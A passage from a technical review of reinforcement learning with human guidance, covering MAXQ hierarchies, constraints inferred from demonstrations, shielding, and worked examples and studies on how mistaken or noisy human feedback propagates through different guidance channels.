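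*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) divides a task into subtasks, each with its own stopping condition and reward for how it ends. In one experiment, a taxi had to deliver passengers who sometimes changed their destination after getting in. The hierarchical agent learned about twice as fast as ordinary Q-learning. But it responded slowly to the new destination because it had to finish driving to the old one, and ordinary Q-learning eventually overtook it.

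MAXQ can miss even the best policy that its hierarchy allows, because it optimizes each subtask separately. Suppose a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and then reach a goal, and each move gives a reward of -1. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. If the programmer rewards both exits equally, the robot takes the nearer door. When it starts 4 moves from the upper door and 2 from the lower one, it therefore takes the lower door and reaches the goal in 8 moves instead of 6. The robot still earns the highest possible score on the "leave the room" subtask, so that score does not reveal the mistake.

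The programmer could fix this by setting the doors' values to −2 and −6, but that requires knowing much of the solution in advance. An easier mistake to spot is letting an exit from the second room also count as finishing that room's subtask. The robot can then go back and forth between the rooms forever and never reach the goal.

One partial remedy is to let the agent reconsider its subtask after every step. In a maze where Dietterich's agent navigated by landmarks, one route through the landmarks took 18 moves, while the shortest path took 10. Reconsidering let the agent take shortcuts and saved about one move per trip on average, but its trips were still about one move longer than the optimal policy's.

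Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the loss comes from committing to subtasks. In a grid world with a penalty of 1 per step, an agent that finished every subtask had an expected return of −12. Letting the same agent reconsider at every step raised the return to −11, and retraining it to act this way raised it to −8. But when the retrained agent had to finish every subtask, its return fell to −14. Both improvements keep the hierarchy fixed, so they cannot restore an action that the programmer left out.

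The direct way to test for a bad structure is to train another agent without it and compare the two. This worked in the taxi task, but in Parr and Russell's maze, ordinary Q-learning still had not caught up with the structured agent after 20,000,000 iterations. In tasks where the structure helps most, the comparison may therefore take too long to reveal the structure's faults.

### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

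People do not always state their constraints, so some methods infer them from behaviour. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a procedure for cases where the reward is known. It alternates between two steps:

1. Find the constraint c that best separates the states the learner visits from those the expert visits, by maximizing J(π, c) − J(π_E, c). Here J measures how much the learner's policy π or the expert's policy π_E violates the constraint.
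2. Train the learner to earn as much reward as possible under that constraint.

Suppose a robot can cross a warehouse through a gap between shelves, but all the demonstrators take a longer route. The learner would use the gap if it were allowed, so the method infers that it is forbidden. This is right if forklifts use the gap, but wrong if the demonstrators didn't know about it. In the second case, the learner avoids the gap and so never discovers the error. If the gap really is forbidden but the demonstrators use it on 10% of trips, the learner may do the same, because the method only requires it to violate the constraint no more than they do.

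A robot's controls can also limit what people demonstrate. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers competent people whose interface forces them into inefficient movements. Imitation copies these movements, and inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards that reflect the same limits. The paper's method lets the robot look for more efficient solutions. This works if the interface caused the inefficient movements, but it would be dangerous if the person made them to avoid a real hazard.

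Small errors matter most near a limit. If a driver goes exactly 50 where the speed limit is 50, a learner may infer that the driver would like to go faster. If the driver slips to 48, the learner may infer that the driver prefers 48. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, point out that some methods depend on demonstrators reaching and respecting limits correctly. They replaced the exact limits with penalties, which worked better than traditional relaxation on noisy demonstrations in three simulated systems. Collecting more data is another option, but *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing methods may need many demonstrations that are close to optimal.

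### Should the learner be able to relax a constraint?

If the learner can relax a constraint, it can correct a designer's mistake. In the first example, trying the forbidden action would reveal that it is worth 10 rather than less than 8. But the learner can also lift a correct constraint by mistake. Suppose another forbidden action earns 12 points 95% of the time and loses 100 points otherwise. Its average value is 6.4, so the designer is right to forbid it. The learner has a 60% chance of seeing no losses in ten trials, and it would then estimate the action's value at 12. Because 12 is higher than 10, the early evidence for lifting this correct constraint would look stronger than the evidence for lifting the mistaken one.

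A fixed constraint protects against this error, but it also preserves any error the designer made. The usual compromise is to keep the constraint fixed while the agent acts and have the designer review it offline. A shield that replaces forbidden actions can record each replacement. These records show where the constraint changes what the agent does, but not how good the blocked actions would have been. The designer can test those actions in a simulator, where an accident does no damage.

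*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates a shield's model directly from a simulated environment, so the user doesn't have to write or inspect it. This avoids errors in copying the simulation's rules by hand. But if the simulation lacks a real hazard, the shield will permit the dangerous action, and testing in the same simulation won't reveal the error.

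## The same mistake sent through each channel

In the last section, a designer wrongly forbade an action worth 10, and the agent settled for one worth 8 without any sign of the loss. If the same misjudgement reaches the agent as a bonus, a label or a demonstration, the damage can be just as permanent or disappear within a few attempts.

### One belief in nine forms

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 10, action B always gives 8, and either one ends the attempt. The agent estimates each action's value as the average reward it has received from that action, starting from 0. It chooses at random on 10% of attempts (ε = 0.1), so while it prefers B, it tries A on 5% of attempts. Without guidance, the agent has a 50% chance of picking A on its first attempt. If it picks B, it takes about 20 more attempts on average to try A. Averaged over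 both cases, it first tries A on attempt 11.

Now suppose a person is convinced that B is worth 10 and A is worth 8. If the person's scores are the only reward, the agent learns these values and always chooses B. A clone trained on the person's demonstrations and an agent that the person forbids to take A also always choose B. All three lose 2 points per decision.

If the person adds a bonus of h to B, the agent compares 10 with 8 + h. A bonus of 1 leaves A ahead, but a bonus of 3 makes B look better permanently. If the person supplies the same belief as a potential instead, it only sets the agent's starting estimates, provided that the agent adds the potential back when it compares actions. The agent tries B, and its estimate for B falls from 10 to 8, so it has no reason to prefer B to the untested A. On average it tries A on attempt 3, sooner than an agent without guidance, because the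 person ranked the actions wrongly but had the right scale. If the person had estimated A at 7, the agent would have needed about 20 attempts.

Labels are more dangerous. With Ĉ = 0.8, each one multiplies the odds in favour of B by 4. In the version of policy shaping that Cederborg and colleagues tested, an agent that knows both true values favours A by only e^(2/1.5) ≈ 3.8 to 1, so a single label is enough to make it favour B. After ten labels, the odds are about 276,000 to 1 in favour of B.

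The person could also state a rule that B is worth at least 2 more than A. To satisfy it, the learner has to misstate one of the values by 4 points, and the penalty is smallest if it misstates the value of the action it has tried less often. With the penalties from the earlier example (C = 10 and μ = 100), the data outweigh the rule once the agent has tried A eleven times, which takes about 220 attempts.

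Stored advice fades sooner. Under the schedule that Bignold and colleagues used, its influence falls by 5 percentage points per attempt, and the agent first tries A on attempt 27 on average. If demonstrations only show the agent that B gives a reward of 8 and it then practises on its own, it takes about 20 attempts to try A.

### A person who knows better but slips

Another person knows that A is better but says the opposite at random 20% of the time. If this person scores actions with +1 or −1, A averages 0.6 and B averages −0.6. After five scores for each action, A has about a 98% chance of being ahead, counting ties as half. A bonus of any size h also favours A, because A earns 10 + 0.8h on average and B earns 8 + 0.2h. Typically, eight of ten labels are right, which gives odds of about 4,100 to 1 in favour of A.

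Repetition makes these slips harmless, but a person states a rule or prohibition only once, so a slip has the same effect as a mistaken belief. One time in five, the person forbids A by mistake, and the agent then loses 2 points on every decision. Averaged over many agents, the loss is 0.4 points per decision. A clone that copies the person's action frequencies has the same average loss, but its loss comes from choosing B a fifth of the time.

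The table assumes that the person gives the potential, the rule, the stored advice and the prohibition once, and gives the other forms repeatedly.

| Form of guidance | Convinced person: final choice | Attempts until corrected | Person who slips: final choice | What could reveal the conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only reward | B | Never | A | Nothing |
| Bonus of h for B | A if h < 2, B if h > 2 | 11 if h < 2, otherwise never | A | The environment reward, recorded separately |
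| Potential | A | 3 | A | The estimate for B drops at once |
| Ten labels, Ĉ = 0.8 | B | Practically never | A | The agent's own values, if it has tried A |
| Rule with slack | A | 220 | A, with a 20% risk of the same delay | A slack of 4 points |
| Stored advice that fades | A | 27 | A, with a 20% risk of the same delay | The agent's own values, once it tries A |
| Cloned demonstrations | B | Never | A on 80% of attempts | Nothing |
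| Demonstrations as a starting point | A | 20 | A | The agent's own values, once it tries A |
| Prohibition | B | Never | A, with a 20% risk of B forever | Nothing |

Most of the delays depend on exploration. With ε = 0.01, the agent tries A a tenth as often, so it takes about 2,200 attempts to correct the rule. Without exploration, the agent would never correct the rule, the stored advice or the starting demonstrations. Fixed payouts also make the example easy, because the agent learns what A is worth from a single try. If payouts varied, it would need more tries to notice a difference of 2 points.

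An agent can also have evidence of a mistake and not use it. The agent with ten wrong labels may have learned that A yields more reward and still choose B, because its formula treats Ĉ as fixed. Yamagata and colleagues' agent, which estimates Ĉ as it learns, would infer from the same labels that the trainer is unreliable.

### People make different mistakes in different channels

The example assumes that a person is equally wrong in every channel, but the Mountain Car trial by Bignold and colleagues suggests otherwise. Ten students scored the agent's actions, and ten others recommended actions. Each student had a five-minute introduction that explained the best strategy, then guided the agent through one attempt. The researchers compared every response with the known best action for that state.

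| | Recommending actions | Scoring actions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 94.9% | 48.5% |
| Steps with a response | 47.3% | 26.9% |

The scores were about as accurate as coin tosses, although the students had been told what the car should do. With only two possible actions, a recommendation as accurate as those in the study would multiply the odds in favour of the right action by about 18 in the Advise formula, while a score would leave the odds almost unchanged. The scorers also leaned towards praise, which made up 66% of their responses on average.

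The difference in accuracy is large enough to be convincing even with twenty people (t = 14.6). The difference in how often they responded is less certain (p = 0.11). It counts as significant in the study only because the threshold is 0.1146 instead of the usual 0.05. The stated reason for this threshold is the small sample, but it is also exactly the p-value of another of the study's results.

In a later simulation, Bignold and colleagues gave an agent scores with the same accuracy and response rate. An agent that used each score once solved the task but did not find the best solution. An agent that stored the scores and gradually phased them out learned faster than one without a trainer, even though more than half of the scores were wrong. The researchers credit storing the scores and phasing them out. But scores this close to chance contain almost no information about the right action,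 so some of the benefit may have come from the scores acting as random bonuses that made the agent explore more.

The channel can also determine whether a false belief matters at all. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) points out that a person who misunderstands how the environment works will plan poor demonstrations but can still compare two finished attempts correctly. For example, someone who demonstrates the wrong direction in the corridor will probably still prefer a recording of the agent leaving to one of it walking into a wall.

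### Assuming too much competence

Ghosal and colleagues also measured what happens when a learner misjudges how reliable people are. Their simulated robot had to infer which tile colours a person valued in a 10-by-10 grid. It learned from demonstrations, comparisons or stops, in which the person picks the point where the robot should have halted. It interpreted all three with the noisily rational model, in which a higher β means the person makes fewer mistakes.

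Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it, because the more competent the learner thinks the person is, the more strongly one slip counts against the truth. If someone picks B over A once by accident, the model gives that choice a probability of 1/(1 + e^(2β)) under the true values, which is 12% for β = 1, 0.25% for β = 3 and 0.005% for β = 5. If the person never slips, underestimating β only makes the learner less certain.

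Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side, whereas Griffith and colleagues recommend slightly overestimating C, which plays a similar role. An important difference is that Griffith and colleagues' agent had an environment reward that could correct it, while Ghosal and colleagues' robot had only the person's feedback.

With the same β for all three kinds of feedback, demonstrations were the most informative when people were highly rational, but comparisons were better when people made many mistakes. A demonstrator can choose any action, including many that reveal little about the goal, but in a comparison the learner picks the two options and can make sure either answer is useful.

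Estimating β from practice tasks with a known goal helped even with some systematic errors. One simulated person was short-sighted and paid too much attention to the most intense moment of an attempt. With this person, a robot that assumed β = 1 lost 37% of the possible improvement over random behaviour, compared with 11% when it estimated β and 5% when it knew the exact biases. But estimating β did not help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. No value of β describes that error well, because β only sets how often people miss the best action.

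A small study with seven people supported the main result. The researchers made the controls slip so that demonstrations were difficult, while comparisons were easy. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Estimating β helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request.

### Which feedback degrades fastest?

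Two newer studies reach different conclusions about demonstrations. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback, mostly for robots learning to walk or run, and added increasing noise. They measured how well each learned reward correlated with the true one. The correlation fell most for ratings and comparisons. It was most stable for descriptions, which assign a value to a whole group of similar situations. For demonstrations, it started lower but changed less.

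However, a lower correlation did not reliably lead to worse behaviour. Some agents did nearly as well as experts even when their rewards correlated poorly with the true reward, and moderate noise sometimes improved performance. The researchers suggest that noise may stop the learner from giving too much weight to tiny differences between similar attempts.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, inferred one reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together. They then corrupted one kind of feedback at a time without telling the learner, and found that corrupting demonstrations reduced performance most. For comparisons and demonstrations, they made the simulated person less reliable than the learner assumed. The table shows how much of its original performance the learner kept in two small grid worlds, averaged over ten runs.

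| Corrupted feedback | Used alone: cliff grid | Used alone: sparse grid | With three sound kinds: cliff grid | With three sound kinds: sparse grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 79% | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| Demonstrations | 19% | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| Ratings | 72% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Stops | 35% | 22% | 100% | 90% |

Combining several kinds of feedback protected the learner well against bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not against bad demonstrations. Corrupting all four at once was about as harmful as corrupting the demonstrations alone.

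The amount of feedback may partly explain this. In these grids, the learner received 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops, but only one demonstration, so mistakes in the demonstration had little chance to average out. Metz and colleagues used 10,000 short segments for each kind of feedback other than descriptions. They also treated a demonstration only as evidence that it was better than random behaviour, which is often still true of a slightly wrong one. Baur and colleagues treated every demonstrated action as a nearly rational choice, so a bad action could mislead the learner much more. The results do not support a general ranking of channels by robustness.

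All three studies also cover only part of the worked example. Their learners infer the reward from human feedback alone, so the studies do not test how an environment reward corrects bonuses, labels or rules.

### Why simulated mistakes can mislead

Simulating teachers who make random mistakes, as *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* does, can make feedback look worse than it is. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned from a small vision-language model that compared images of its behaviour and was wrong 45.8% of the time. The agent failed completely when the researchers instead reversed the same share of correct labels at random.

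The vision-language model made most of its mistakes on pairs of similar images, where the choice mattered little. Random reversals also affect pairs with an obvious difference. When 45.8% of labels are reversed, the better option's lead shrinks to 8.4% of its original size, so the learner would need roughly 140 times as many labels. In a simulated walking task in the same study, the agent's return fell from 848 with 10% of labels randomly reversed to 120 with 40% reversed.

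Random reversals can also make feedback look better than it is, because they don't simulate someone who is convinced of a wrong answer, like the person in the worked example. Metz and colleagues used a more realistic method, adding noise to the underlying reward so that close comparisons were reversed more often than clear ones. They acknowledge this may underestimate errors from misclicks and misunderstandings. A person who misunderstands the task can be consistently wrong about even the clearest cases.

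Comparisons between channels also have to account for effort. Bignold and colleagues gave scorers and recommenders the same half second per step, so their result fairly compares what people can do in the same time. The simulated studies have no such common measure. Baur and colleagues held the number of inputs equal and found that, in the small grids, using them all for one informative kind of feedback often beat dividing them among several. But their test counted a demonstration and a rating as one input each, although a demonstration contains many decisions and usually takes longer to give. Ghosal and colleagues also left out the time and mental effort that each request takes. How fragile a channel looks per input may therefore not show whether it is a good use of a person's time.
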